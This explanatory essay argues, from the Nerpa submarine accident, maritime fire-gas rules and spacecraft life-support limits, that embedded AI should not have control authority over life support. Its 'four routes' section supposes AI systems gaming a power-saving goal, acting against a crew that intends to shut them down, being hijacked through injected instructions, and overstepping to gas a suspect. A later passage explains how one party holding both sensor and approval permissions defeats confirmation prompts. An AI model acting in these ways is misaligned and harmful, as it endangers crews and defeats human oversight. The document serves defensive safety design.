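# Keeping embedded AI away from a ship's life-support controls

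## What a ship's life-support controls do, and how a command to them can kill

An environmental control and life support system (ECLSS) supplies breathable air and water and maintains pressure and a tolerable temperature in a closed vessel. Submarines and spacecraft cannot carry a crew without one. A merchant ship has open air outside, but its engine rooms, holds and cabins are enclosed, and its crew can shut off their ventilation or flood some of them with fire-fighting gas. Here, "ship" covers all of these vessels.

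Embedded AI means a learned or reasoning system installed in the ship and connected to its data or controls. It could be useful in life support, where much of the work is watching sensors for weeks. It could also kill people aboard if it can send the wrong command to a valve. How much control it should have depends on what each piece of equipment does and how quickly a bad command would cause harm.

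### The functions

A life-support function is any function whose loss or misuse can make an occupied space unlivable. This includes the air plant, atmosphere alarms and the release of fire-extinguishing gas. ECSS's *Environmental control and life support (ECLS)* (2008), a standard shared by European space agencies and companies, covers pressure, temperature, humidity, air circulation, oxygen, carbon dioxide, trace gases, water, food and waste, along with the response to leaks, fire and poisoned air.

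A crew member uses about 0.82 kg of oxygen on a day that includes exercise, according to the NASA medical office's brief *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023). Spacecraft carry oxygen in tanks, make it from water with electricity, or get it from chemical "candles". Too little oxygen is dangerous, and so is too much, because it feeds fires. The supply equipment can also burn. The journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan recounts in *Aerospace America* that an oxygen candle caught fire on the Russian station Mir in 1997. It threw out a three-foot flame for several minutes, and the smoke took hours to clear.

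The same crew member exhales about 1.04 kg of carbon dioxide a day, which builds up in a sealed cabin unless a machine removes it. The main American unit on the International Space Station dries cabin air in one bed of material and then passes it through a bed of zeolite, a porous mineral that traps carbon dioxide. Meanwhile, the unit heats a second zeolite bed, already full, and opens it to the vacuum of space, which draws the trapped gas away. When the working bed fills, valves switch the two zeolite beds' roles. If the controller stops switching them, the working bed stays full and carbon dioxide rises in the cabin. A controller that opened the wrong valves at the same time could in principle open the cabin to space, unless the hardware prevents it.

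Pressure control adds gas to make up for leaks and releases gas to prevent over-pressure. Crews also vent gas to empty an airlock before a spacewalk or to get rid of a poisoned atmosphere. Loss of pressure killed the only people to have died above the boundary of space, the three cosmonauts of Soyuz 11, as they returned from the station Salyut 1 in 1971.

A wrong temperature command leaves more time for correction. NASA's current human-system standard for spaceflight (NASA, 2026) requires a cabin system that can change the temperature by at least 1 °C an hour, within an operating range of roughly 18 to 27 °C. A system that only met this minimum would take five hours to warm a cabin from 22 °C to 27 °C.

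Fans, dampers (flaps that open or close a duct) and doors control which air reaches which people. Without gravity, warm breath does not rise, so pockets of stale air form in a spacecraft with weak air flow. The former astronaut Janet Kavandi told O'Callaghan that a colleague floated into a corner to fetch a bag and became lightheaded and nauseated, because carbon dioxide had collected there. The colleague recovered after moving away. On any ship, closing a damper can keep smoke out of a compartment, but if the smoke is already inside, the closed damper and a locked door can trap people with it.

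Fire-fighting gas is the most dangerous thing on the list. Ships use carbon dioxide in engine rooms, paint lockers, vehicle decks and stores of flammable liquid. It puts out flames mainly by absorbing their heat and, to a lesser degree, by diluting what burns. A large engine-room system may need 20,000 pounds, about nine tonnes, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*. The American modules of the space station also use carbon dioxide, but NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* describes it as coming in portable extinguishers, two to a module, which someone has to pick up and point at the fire.

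The last life-support function is the alarm. NASA requires the vehicle to alert the crew, both locally and remotely, when pressure, humidity, temperature, oxygen or carbon dioxide goes outside its safe limits. Alarms do not change the air, but they count as life support because a crew cannot repair a slow failure it does not know about.

### From sensor to valve, and where an AI could join

Most of these functions use the same chain of parts. For cabin temperature, a sensor might measure 19 °C. A simple controller compares that with its set point, the target value, say 22 °C, and opens a valve or speeds up a fan until the two match. A supervisory computer above the controller can change the set point, for example to save power while the crew sleeps (supervisory control). The crew, at the top, read the displays, choose the targets and can take back the function and operate it by hand (crew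 override). ECSS requires every life-support system to have a manual override, as well as sensors, alarms and a link to the vessel's data network.

NASA also requires local and remote control of pressure, humidity, temperature, ventilation and oxygen, because a crew about to dock with an empty vehicle needs somebody to make its air breathable before they open the hatch. A spacecraft built to this standard therefore already lets a distant operator change the air. An AI given permission to use the same remote controls may be able to change it without any new valve or motor.

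An AI could join the chain at four points, and its power grows with each.

The AI could be allowed only to read data. The NASA standard, for example, suggests sampling the gases every 5 seconds, or 17,280 times a day for each gas, and the pressure every second. The AI could use trends in those readings to detect a deteriorating scrubber well before an alarm sounds. Although it might miss a fault, it could not cause one, provided that the connection really carries data only from the life-support system to the AI.

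The embedded AI could give advice, which a person would then carry out or refuse. This protection depends on the person's attention, and someone who has approved two hundred sound recommendations may not check the next one carefully.

The AI could change set points, while a simple controller still operates the equipment. If that controller has fixed upper and lower bounds, the AI can only choose among tolerable values. Without bounds, a set point of zero has the same effect as switching the equipment off.

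Finally, it could operate valves, fans and gas releases directly. Only separate safeguards, if the designers have fitted any, could then stop a bad decision from reaching the equipment.

### What people can breathe

Lungs respond to the partial pressure of a gas, the share of the total pressure that the gas contributes, more than to its percentage. For oxygen the NASA standard uses the pressure a person actually inhales:

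inspired oxygen = (total pressure − 47) × oxygen fraction

All pressures are in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Ordinary air at sea level gives an inspired oxygen pressure of (760 − 47) × 0.209, or 149 mmHg, where the 47 allows for the water vapour that the airways add. This is near the middle of NASA's target range of 145 to 155. The lower limit is 127 mmHg averaged over an hour, with medical monitoring, and the reading must never fall below 122.

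NASA limits carbon dioxide to an hourly average of 3 mmHg, about 0.39% of the air at sea-level pressure. Earlier requirements allowed 3.8 to 7.5 mmHg, but NASA lowered the limit because astronauts were getting headaches. In records from 49 astronauts on the station, 19 had reported at least one. The limit is meant to protect comfort and health over months, and it is far below the level that disables anyone. Three experiments that NASA cites, including one with submarine officers, found no clear loss of judgement at concentrations normal in spacecraft and submarines, so a crew slightly over the limit should still be able to think clearly enough to deal with the problem.

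Much higher concentrations of carbon dioxide disable people. The EPA lists headache, trouble with sight and hearing, laboured breathing and tremors at 4 to 7%. Between 7 and 10%, people can lose consciousness within a few minutes to an hour. Between 10 and 15%, drowsiness, severe muscle twitching and unconsciousness come within several minutes. Above 17%, a person loses purposeful control, convulses and dies within one minute of first inhaling the gas.

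Total pressure has its own limits. NASA sets a range of 34.5 to 103 kPa (5 to 15 psi) for indefinite exposure. To protect ears and lungs, it also limits the rate of changes larger than 1 psi to 13.5 psi a minute. At that rate, a venting cabin of ordinary air would drop below the 122 mmHg oxygen floor in about 15 seconds and below the 5 psi floor in about 43. Crossing the oxygen floor does not kill at once, but the margin is thin. NASA also requires that any commanded pressure change stop within 1 psi of a crew member's order to pause, or about four and a half seconds at the maximum rate.

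### Thirty-nine hours and one minute

The two ways in which carbon dioxide can kill a crew run on very different clocks. The slow one begins when the scrubbers stop. Perry, in *The Impacts of Cabin Atmosphere Quality Standards and Control Loads*, a paper by an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, gives the balance that designers use:

dC/dt = r/V − (ηQ/V) × C

*C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the cabin, *r* is the rate at which the crew produces it, *V* is the cabin volume, *Q* is the air flow through the scrubber, and *η* is the fraction of carbon dioxide that the scrubber catches on each pass. The first term describes the carbon dioxide the crew adds, and the second describes what the scrubber removes.

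If four people are sealed in a cabin of 100 m³ and the scrubber stops, nothing removes the carbon dioxide they breathe out. They produce 4 × 1.04 kg a day, which is 173 grams an hour, or 1.73 grams an hour for each cubic metre of air. Pure carbon dioxide at room temperature weighs about 1,824 grams per cubic metre, so the concentration rises by 0.095 percentage points an hour. Starting at 0.3%, it takes about 39 hours to reach 4%.

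| Carbon dioxide | What the level means | Hours after the scrubber stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39% | Hourly limit in the standard (NASA) | 1 |
| 1.97% | Off-nominal level, immediate action needed (Perry) | 18 |
| 2.63% | Emergency level (Perry) | 25 |
| 4% | Headache, laboured breathing, tremors begin (EPA) | 39 |
| 7% | Unconsciousness possible within minutes to an hour (EPA) | 71 |

If the oxygen supply stopped at the same moment, the crew's breathing would lower the oxygen level by about a tenth of a percentage point an hour. Oxygen would reach the 122 mmHg floor after about 37 hours, close to the time when carbon dioxide reached 4%.

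The crew could sleep through the start of a carbon dioxide buildup. Sleeping people produce less of the gas, and eight hours of sleep would raise the cabin's level only from 0.3% to about 0.8%. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, three astronauts sheltered in the lunar lander, which had too few absorbent canisters for them. Carbon dioxide rose to 14.9 mmHg, but engineers on the ground had time to work out how to fit the command module's differently shaped canisters with plastic bags, duct tape and a suit hose. The level then fell to 1 mmHg.

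Turning the scrubber down is less dangerous than turning it off. By the same equation, the steady-state concentration is r/(ηQ), so halving the flow doubles the carbon dioxide. A cabin held at 3 mmHg would rise over a day or so to 6 mmHg, about 0.8%, and stay there. NASA has reports of nausea, fatigue and poor sleep above 4.5 mmHg, so the crew would probably feel the effects, but nobody would pass out.

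Carbon dioxide released to put out a fire can kill within a minute. To flood a whole room, designers use a concentration of at least 34%, twice the level that kills that quickly. Some fuels need more, such as hydrogen, which needs 75%. In the same 100 m³ cabin, 34% amounts to about 62 kg of carbon dioxide, which four people would take fifteen days to breathe out.

The fatal minute starts when someone first breathes the gas, which is some time after the command. The bottles take time to empty and the room takes time to fill, and fire codes call for an alarm and a delay before discharge so that people can get out. The crew has only that time to act. A stopped scrubber leaves time for a person to notice, ask for a second opinion, wake the engineer and switch to a spare. But crew override is of very little use once gas is flowing, so any human judgement has to come before the command to release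 it takes effect.

A crew won't always have 39 hours. The time shrinks in proportion to the cabin's volume, so the same four people in a 10 m³ capsule would have about four hours. A pocket of bad air can form behind a stopped fan much sooner, as Kavandi's colleague found. The extra time also helps only if the crew knows something is wrong. If an AI could both stop the scrubber and alter the reading, the crew would find out only when they got headaches.

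Fast emergencies are another reason to automate. A crew may not get to a valve in time during a leak or a fire, and ECSS requires automated safety functions because people in bad air can lose the ability to reach or work the controls. This is a good reason to have automatic devices but a weaker reason to make them intelligent, since a device that closes a valve when pressure falls too quickly needs a sensor and a threshold but no information about the mission.

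### Must work, must not work

Engineers call a function "must-work" if it is hazardous when it fails to operate, as carbon dioxide removal is. A "must-not-work" function, such as cabin venting, is hazardous when it operates at the wrong time, for example while people are in the cabin.

Must-work and must-not-work functions need opposite kinds of protection. Designers give a must-work function spares, separate power and a simple controller that keeps running when the computer above it fails. They give a must-not-work function barriers called inhibits, all of which must be removed before it can operate. Each barrier added to a must-work function makes it more likely to be off when the crew needs it.

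Some equipment falls in both classes. Fire-extinguishing gas must be released into a burning engine room once everyone has left, but not while a mechanic is still inside. Ventilation must normally run, yet NASA accepts that a crew may shut it down after a fire or a toxic release to avoid spreading the poison. No single setting is always safe for such equipment, because the right command depends on facts such as whether the room is empty, and an AI may have those facts wrong.

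### Four routes to a lethal command

An AI with authority over a ship's life-support controls could harm people by mistake, while pursuing a goal, at an attacker's direction, or while trying to help someone.

An AI with no harmful motive could still give a dangerous command by mistake. Fixed sensors can miss local build-ups of carbon dioxide. An AI that gets a good reading from a sensor beside a fresh-air outlet might slow the fans while someone sleeps in stale air at the far end of the module. It might also mistake steam for smoke, or conclude that a compartment is empty because a door sensor has failed.

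Harm in pursuit of a goal happens when the AI has the facts right but sacrifices air quality to another goal. Perry estimates that scrubbing equipment designed to hold a cabin's carbon dioxide at 1.6 mmHg would draw more than 1.3 kW on average, against 0.8 kW at 3 mmHg. An AI scored on power saved could therefore save half a kilowatt by letting the air get worse, and it would keep going past 3 mmHg if that saved more power and nothing stopped it. A graver case is an AI that treats the crew as an obstacle, for instance because they intend to shut it down. The popular image of this is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which kills most of its crew, some of them by cutting off their life support as they hibernate.

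An attacker who takes over the AI gains whatever authority it has. The attacker could do this by breaking into the computer that runs the AI, feeding it false sensor readings, or slipping instructions into a document it reads. The AI may then open a valve that should stay shut, even if it is working exactly as its builders intended.

The last route is dangerous even though it is meant to protect people, which is why some might be tempted to permit it. If an AI that controls the doors and the air concludes that someone aboard is about to sabotage the reactor or attack a crewmate, it could lock the suspect in and lower the oxygen until they pass out. The AI would be acting on partial evidence that somebody may have staged, and changing the air affects everyone in the compartment, including anyone the AI has not noticed. No dose reliably makes people unconscious without harming them. In EPA's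 figures for carbon dioxide, unconsciousness occurs from 7% upward and death within a minute above 17%, and how quickly a person succumbs between those levels varies a good deal.

Better sensors and more testing reduce error but do little against an intruder. Network security does nothing about an AI that pursues the wrong goal on its own. Training an AI to care about people could make the last of the four routes more likely if the AI can also act on that concern. All four routes end in a command to the same few devices, so a safeguard at the device that does not depend on why the command was sent can work against all of them.

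Engineers set out the reasons for trusting such a safeguard in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The claim might be that the AI cannot open the cabin vent while anyone is aboard. The evidence might be a wiring diagram that shows no connection from the AI's computer to the vent, and tests in which engineers gave that computer full control of everything it could reach, then tried and failed to open the vent. If an AI is allowed to manage the air on a station because the station will be empty for six months, that justification no longer applies once the first crew member boards.

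## The submarine Nerpa, 2008: a gas system given an automatic mode

On 8 November 2008 the fire-extinguishing system of the Russian nuclear submarine *Nerpa* released gas into two occupied compartments and killed 20 people. The submarine had no AI aboard, but its gas system had a new automatic mode. The investigators' account of the accident centers on a prompt for permission before the release, a safeguard that a designer might well place between an AI and a gas valve.

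### The accident

The Amur shipyard in Russia's Far East began building the *Nerpa* in 1991, ran out of money and finished the boat many years later. In autumn 2008 it was on sea trials, and the Russian navy had not yet accepted it for service. Digges (2008), a reporter for the environmental group Bellona, put the number aboard at 208, almost three times the normal crew of 73. Of these, 81 were navy personnel and the rest were civilians, mostly from the yards that had built or fitted out the boat.

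At about half past eight in the evening, during the boat's first run under water, the system sealed two forward compartments and filled them with gas. In a Bellona (2008) analysis, Alexander Nikitin, a former submarine captain, explained that trial crews often rest in the bow compartment because there are not enough bunks, so many of those inside may have been asleep. A submerged crew also keeps the doors between compartments shut, which made escape harder.

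The submarine surfaced, the crew aired the compartments, and the boat returned to port under its own power with its reactor undamaged. Three servicemen and 17 civilians had died. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, counts 41 injured. Early reports gave 21, and prosecutors later cited 38.

### From hand release to automatic release

Russian submariners call the system LOKh, an abbreviation for "submarine volumetric chemical" protection. Each compartment has a station that can send gas into that compartment or a neighbouring one. The gas, a Freon refrigerant, puts out fires by displacing oxygen and interfering with the chemistry of burning. The navy introduced the system after a deadly fire on the submarine K-19. In earlier versions, sailors had to release the gas by hand from the duty console.

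The newest version could also respond automatically to smoke or an abnormal rise in temperature, according to Altair's *Nerpa* (2008), an article from a Polish defence publisher. This could save a boat when nobody reaches the console in time, but a false reading could also trigger the system. Altair adds that crews often switched the automatic mode off because the system had malfunctioned before.

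Experts disagreed about how automated the Nerpa's gas system was. Koroliuk, a veteran of the Pacific Fleet's submarines, wrote in *Nerpa vs Chakra* (2011) that the new software, Molibden-I, could release gas without authorisation from the central command post. Dmitry Romanov, a former deputy chief designer at the Rubin submarine design bureau, said in Altair's *Marynarz winien awarii na Nerpie?* (2008) that a sailor must confirm every release, and can do so from a local panel only if that panel has lost its link to the central post.

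Kramnik (2008), a military commentator for the news agency RIA Novosti, also wrote in *Another Tragedy Strikes Russian Nuke Sub Fleet* that a person has to start the release. But Kramnik assumed that the *Nerpa* had the standard system, and several reports of a new one weaken that assumption. Romanov's description fits the investigators' account best, because that account includes a request for permission.

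### The investigators' account

Five days after the accident, investigators announced that a crew member had set off the system without permission and had confessed. He was Dmitry Grobov, a petty officer who had been on watch. Juries later acquitted him twice, so the following is an accusation that prosecutors failed to prove. Altair, relying on sources close to the military prosecutors, described these steps:

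1. During the trials, the access codes for the local control panels stood on the panels in pencil. Each panel duplicated the central panel's functions for its own section, so anyone standing there could use them.
2. Grobov changed the sensor settings so that a compartment at 30 °C gave a reading of 78 °C.
3. The computer registered a fire and displayed a request to confirm the release of gas.
4. Grobov confirmed it, and the gas flowed.

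Accounts differ on why he pressed the buttons. Prosecutors said he did it out of "boredom", the Russian state news agency TASS reported. Russian newspapers said he had thought the panel was not connected to anything. Digges (2008) later reported that former submariners thought he had probably made a mistake while following a superior's order. The authorities also arrested a section commander who had allegedly watched him and done nothing.

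An anonymous source told the newspaper *Kommersant* that the boat's data recorder showed a sudden, sharp rise in temperature and that the fire system had "reacted as programmed". That would do little to establish the cause, because the recorder stored the reading that the system received, and a person at the panel, a broken sensor or a software error could each have produced the same jump.

### Doubts and two acquittals

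According to an Interfax report that Altair cites, the gas system had already malfunctioned that summer, and engineers from the acceptance team had brought it under control. Koroliuk quotes another newspaper's report of a similar incident after the accident, while the boat was at the shipyard's quay, and of rumours that the software was faulty. Koroliuk was writing in the captain's defence, and the evidence for the second incident is weaker than for the first. Still, if the system malfunctioned without Grobov at the panel, there is reason to doubt that the accident required any action by him.

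At first, the regional governor said a preliminary inquiry had found no human error. Colleagues described Grobov as an experienced specialist, and retired officers told *Kommersant* that one man could not have started the system alone, because it required several levels of confirmation. Some colleagues suspected that he had confessed under pressure. He withdrew his signed confession at trial and pleaded not guilty, according to TASS's *Prosecutor office to appeal acquittal in Nerpa nuke submarine case*.

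Prosecutors tried him with the captain, Dmitry Lavrentyev, whom they accused of failing to train the crew on the new equipment. In 2011 a jury acquitted both men and found it unproved that the "human factor" had set off the system. The military panel of Russia's Supreme Court overturned the verdict in May 2012. A second jury acquitted them unanimously in April 2013, and the prosecution said it would appeal again.

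Both trials were closed to the public, so outsiders cannot weigh the evidence. The acquittals leave open whether a man at a panel caused the release or the sensor, the software or the central computer failed. Altair reported that a central computer fault was suspected. Such a fault would also explain why many people heard no warning in time.

The gas may have been more poisonous than the crew expected. Nikitin described the standard agent, Freon 114B-2, as low in toxicity, but TASS, reporting on the criminal case, attributes the injuries to Freon and tetrachloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. A rough calculation gives some support to the idea that poisoning mattered. Altair estimated that 120 kg reached the compartment where people died, and that much of either chemical makes less than 20 cubic metres of vapour. This would displace only a modest part of the air in a large compartment, although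 someone directly under the outlet would get far more. The solvent's presence is fairly well sourced, but the explanation for it, that the tanks held a cheap substitute for the proper mixture, is an allegation by the captain's lawyer.

### How each barrier reportedly failed

The access code was supposed to keep untrained people away from the controls, but it stopped nobody because it was pencilled on the panel. The boat was carrying 127 civilian visitors.

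The temperature sensor should have made the gas release depend on the compartment's actual temperature. If the investigators were right, a user could change the sensor's reading from the same panel that controlled the gas. Nobody has described a check that compared the 78 °C reading with a second thermometer or a smoke detector, or that flagged a jump of 48 degrees.

The confirmation prompt should have brought in a second person's judgement, but it allegedly went to the man who had just changed the reading. He may not have understood it, because the system's instructions were in English. The Naval Submarine League traces the new system to the Indian navy, the boat's intended user, and Koroliuk blames headquarters for posting a crew that did not know English. A person who cannot read a question may press "yes" to clear the screen. Under Romanov's rule, though, the local panel should not have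 accepted an answer while its link to the central post worked. Either the link was down, the new software did not follow the rule, or the investigators' account is wrong.

The alarm should have sounded before the gas was released. One shipyard worker, Viktor Rivk, remembered a siren followed immediately by gas. Two other survivors whom Digges quotes, Denis Kashevarov and Sergei Anshakov, said the siren came only after the gas started flowing. Kashevarov passed out when a second wave of gas arrived. Nikitin estimated that people have two to three minutes to put on breathing equipment before the vapour poisons them, so a late alarm leaves them less time. Some of the sleepers may not have heard it.

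Portable breathing sets were the last protection against the gas. Altair reported that there were too few for everyone aboard, while a member of the investigating commission said there were enough. Rivk recalled that nearly everyone in his section had one, but thought some had not put theirs on quickly enough. Survivors also said that some sets did not work or gave out within minutes. Kramnik estimated that even a working set lasts only 10 to 30 minutes, depending on how hard the wearer breathes. Nikolai Markovtsev, a retired captain, said that civilians on sea trials often walked around without their sets and that their safety briefings were a formality.

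The crew had little chance of stopping the release once it began because, according to Nikitin, the system has no quick way to interrupt the discharge. He also described an accident in 1977, when a watch officer on an older submarine released the gas into his own compartment by mistake. The officer was alone and awake, and he escaped into the next compartment and shut the door behind him. Dozens of people on the Nerpa, some asleep and many new to submarines, could not escape that way.

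### One party with both keys

A confirmation prompt is useful because it adds a second, separate decision. The sensor supplies evidence of a fire, and a person decides whether that evidence justifies the gas. The probability of a wrongful release is then:

P(release) = P(false reading) × P(approval, given the false reading)

Suppose the chance of a false fire reading on a given voyage is 1 in 100, and an independent officer would wrongly approve 1 in 100 of the resulting requests to release the gas. The chance of a wrongful release is then 1 in 10,000. If whoever produces the false reading also answers the prompt and intends to approve the release, the second probability is close to 1. The overall chance rises to about 1 in 100, so the prompt adds almost no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly independent safeguards.

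An AI could acquire both keys through permissions that seem harmless on their own. Sensors drift, so a ship's owner might let the AI recalibrate them. Crews tire of routine prompts, so the owner might also let the AI answer those. An AI with both permissions would not have to find a code written in pencil, and it could carry out every step that the investigators attributed to Grobov.

The AI could enter a false temperature by accident. If the temperature were 30 °C (86 °F) and the AI typed 86 into a field for degrees Celsius, the reading would be even higher than the alleged 78 °C. The fire system would then request permission to release gas, and the AI, checking the temperature, would mistake its own error for evidence of a fire. An attacker controlling the AI, or an AI pursuing its own aim, could produce the same sequence on purpose.

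Sending the prompt to a human officer is not enough if the AI can still change the reading, because a conscientious officer who sees 78 °C and a request for gas might well approve. The officer needs evidence that the AI cannot alter, such as a thermometer with separate wiring, a camera outside the AI's network or a telephone call to the compartment. Kramnik similarly argued that the command post needs to be able to talk to the people in the compartment because ordinary alarms sometimes malfunction.

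Even with good evidence of a fire, the system can also release gas into the wrong compartment. Kramnik recounts a 1976 accident on another Soviet submarine in which this occurred because a shipyard had painted the wrong number on part of the gas system during repairs. An AI that could edit the list matching valves to compartments could cause the same accident, even if a careful officer had to approve each release. Access to that list therefore needs the same protection as access to the sensors.

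The simplest remedy is to give the AI neither permission. If it must recalibrate fire sensors, designers could block the gas system from acting on a recalibrated sensor until a crew member has checked it against an independent thermometer. A real fire could start during the check, so the crew would still need a way to release the gas by hand. Merchant-ship rules already require two separate controls for releasing carbon dioxide into many occupied spaces, and a program that could operate both would defeat the purpose of having two.

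The comparison with AI is limited because the *Nerpa* had ordinary programmed automation and, in the investigators' account, a person supplied both the false reading and the approval. If a faulty sensor or computer caused the release instead, the accident would be evidence of the danger of an automatic mode that acts on bad data while people are in the room, but it would be weak evidence about confirmation prompts.

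An AI could also do more damage than a sailor at a local panel. Grobov's panel covered one section of the boat, but an AI on the ship's network might reach every section within seconds. However, designers can restrict an AI more thoroughly than they can restrict a sailor, who has to work within reach of the panel while on watch. They can leave out any connection between the AI's computer and the gas system.

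## Merchant-ship rules for gas release, ventilation and computer control

On most merchant ships, the crew has to release fire-fighting gas by hand. The rule comes from the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main safety treaty of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency. The details are in the Fire Safety Systems (FSS) Code, which is mandatory under SOLAS. Each ship's flag state, the country that registers it, enforces the code. Rules on software come from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members inspect ships and certify their equipment.

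These rules would keep an embedded AI from controlling gas release on nearly any ship that follows them, but they restrict its control of the fans much less.

### Releasing the gas

IMO's *Adoption of Amendments to the International Code for Fire Safety Systems* (2006) replaced the FSS Code's chapter on gas systems, with effect from July 2010. To flood an engine room with carbon dioxide under the new text, a crew member goes through these steps:

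1. The crew member opens a release box marked for that room. If the box is locked, the key is behind breakable glass beside it.
2. An alarm starts automatically, usually because the door of the box has opened. People in the room must be able to hear it with all the machinery running, and there must be a visual warning too.
3. The crew member uses one control to open the valve on the pipe into the room.
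4. The crew member uses a separate control to discharge the gas from its storage bottles.

The alarm must run for as long as people need to leave, and for at least 20 seconds before the gas comes out.

The mechanism must also prevent anyone from working the two controls in the wrong order. A British government notice, *CO2 operating controls*, describes a ship that had two controls, as the code required when it was built, but nothing to ensure that the pipe valve opened before the bottles discharged. The ship's valves could not open against a large difference in pressure, so gas released too early could have jammed them shut and never reached the fire.

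The chapter lets one officer work both controls, so the arrangement guards against a knocked lever better than against a bad decision. Investigators alleged the same weakness on the *Nerpa*, where they said one man supplied both the false reading and the approval.

The code bans automatic release unless the flag state permits it. Before the 2006 amendments, the EPA quoted an older SOLAS text that made an exception only for local systems, which aim gas at a particular hazard instead of filling a room. The current wording gives each flag state more discretion, so an owner who wanted an AI to release gas would need permission only from the ship's own flag state.

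On ships that store carbon dioxide as a refrigerated liquid at low pressure, the code does allow a device to regulate automatically how much gas enters a room, provided that the crew can also do this by hand.

An AI cannot operate a release box that works only by hand. If a shipyard fitted electric actuators to the controls so that an officer could use them from the bridge, software with access to those actuators could follow the correct sequence of opening the valve, waiting 20 seconds and discharging the bottles. Automatic release would still be banned, but no physical barrier would prevent it.

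### Where the protections stop

IMO's *Adoption of Amendments to the International Code for Fire Safety Systems* (2012) requires the alarm and the two controls only for vehicle decks, holds with refrigerated containers, spaces that people can enter through doors or hatches, and other places where they normally work. Ordinary cargo holds need no automatic warning, as IMO's *Unified Interpretations of Chapters 5, 9 and 10 of the FSS Code* (2015) confirms. Small spaces such as paint lockers are also exempt from the alarm if their only release control is local.

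American rules for passenger vessels go further, requiring a heat-operated automatic release as well as manual controls on any system that holds no more than 300 pounds (136 kg) of carbon dioxide and has its bottles inside the protected space. The trade magazine WorkBoat describes an accident with such a device, taken from a US Coast Guard safety alert. A ship's chief mate was testing the fire detectors with a heat gun while a Coast Guard inspector watched. The mate mistook the release actuator, which was connected directly to the gas bottle by a tube, for a detector and heated it. Carbon dioxide discharged above their heads without delay or warning. Rescuers pulled the mate out unconscious and revived him.

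The code's strongest protections keep the gas out of spaces that passengers use. The 2012 amendments forbid carbon dioxide systems on "special category" vehicle decks, the enclosed decks that passengers can enter. If a ship carries passengers in a gas-protected cargo space, its crew must blank off the gas connection by closing the pipe with a solid plate or plug, so that neither a person nor a computer can release gas into the space by command.

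### How long people have to get out

Twenty seconds is a short time to leave an engine room several decks deep. The code requires at least 85% of the gas to enter a machinery space within two minutes. It also usually requires enough gas to fill 40% of the room's volume, calculated at 0.56 m³ per kilogram. A 1,000 m³ room would then need 400 m³ of gas, or about 714 kg.

At the slowest permitted rate, about 2.8 m³ of gas would enter the room every second. If the gas mixed evenly and pushed some of the mixture out of the room, the concentration would reach the lethal level of 17% about 66 seconds after the flow began. It would reach that level sooner near a nozzle. With a 20-second alarm before the release, a person would have less than a minute and a half to escape from the time the alarm started. Escape would be much harder once the gas began to flow because, according to EPA, the discharge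 is loud and cuts visibility, and the gas disorients people.

### The record of accidents

EPA searched for incidents, on land and at sea, in which carbon dioxide fire systems had injured or killed people. It found 51 incidents from 1975 to the late 1990s, with 72 deaths and 145 injuries. Older records brought the total to 62 incidents and 119 deaths.

In a 1998 conference paper, *Examining the Risks of Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, Skaggs gave an earlier, lower count of 40 incidents and 56 deaths since 1975. Both counts are probably too low, since many agencies did not have to report accidents and fire records seldom show whether the gas or the fire killed someone.

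The paper puts the marine share of incidents since 1975 at 68%. But that percentage matches the share in the United States and Canada (13 of 19 incidents), not the share of all 40 incidents worldwide. In EPA's longer list, 24 of the 62 incidents, or 39%, were marine.

Of the 37 incidents whose causes Skaggs lists, 26 happened during maintenance on or near the gas system, not after a decision to fight a fire. Workers hit, stepped on or fell against parts that released the gas. On one US Navy supply ship, a man repairing an overhead light slipped and stepped on the activation valve. On the cargo ship *Cape Diamond*, two people died when a crew tested the system with a small puff of gas. Nobody had cleared the engine room, and the main valve was not fully closed.

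These accidents are a reason not to overstate how safe human control is. Putting two controls in a box doesn't prevent someone from releasing gas by stepping on a valve at the bottles. The record also can't show whether a machine would do better, because it contains too few automatic releases and no count of the ships equipped for them.

A lock-out would have helped in many of these cases. It is a device, such as a hand valve on the gas pipe, that physically prevents discharge while people are working in the room. NFPA 12, the American standard for carbon dioxide systems, requires one when people unfamiliar with the system are in the protected space. A closed hand valve would block a discharge commanded by an AI as well as one a person triggered by accident, as long as the AI doesn't control a motor that can open the valve.

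### Stopping the air

Fans feed a fire with oxygen and can carry smoke into other spaces. SOLAS therefore requires that the crew be able to stop powered ventilation from outside the space it serves, at a position that a fire in that space would not easily cut off. The crew must also be able to close the main air inlets and outlets from outside. The closing devices must be easy to reach, be permanently marked and show whether they are open or shut.

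Passenger ships have an additional rule because smoke can spread through hundreds of cabins. On a ship carrying more than 36 passengers, the crew must be able to stop all the accommodation fans from either of two positions. These must be as far apart as practicable, so that if smoke blocks the way to one, the crew can still use the other.

SOLAS permits computers to run fans, which is sensible because a modern passenger ship has too many for people to adjust by hand. But the emergency stop has to work even if the computer is commanding the fans to run. The safest arrangement is a switch that cuts the power between the controller and the motor. If the stop button only sends the AI a signal, the AI could leave the fans running, or restart them a minute later because the cabins were getting warm.

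### Three categories of computer

IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), known as Unified Requirement E22, covers shipboard software that controls equipment, raises alarms or performs safety functions. It applies to ships whose owners signed the building contract on or after 1 July 2024. For other ships it may serve as guidance. It ranks systems by what could happen if they failed:

| Category | Effect of failure | Typical functions | Checks by the classification society |
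|---|---|---|---|
| I | No danger | Monitoring, information, administration | Normally none |
| II | Could eventually cause danger | Alarms and controls that keep the ship working and habitable | Approves the design documents and witnesses the tests |
| III | Could immediately cause danger or catastrophe | Propulsion, steering, safety functions | As for II, with stricter rules on data links |

The supplier of a Category II or III system first tests the software by varying its inputs and checking its outputs, then tests the whole system, including its response to simulated faults. A surveyor from the classification society watches a further test at the factory, another after installation on the ship, and a final test of the connected systems working together.

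Categories II and III go through much the same tests, and their main technical difference is in communications. A single failed data link must not disable a Category III function, and Category III systems may not use wireless links unless the society has specifically considered an engineering analysis. For both categories, the crew must have a local or manual way to compensate if remote control is lost. The choice between Categories I and II therefore matters most, because a Category I system may reach the ship without any outside check.

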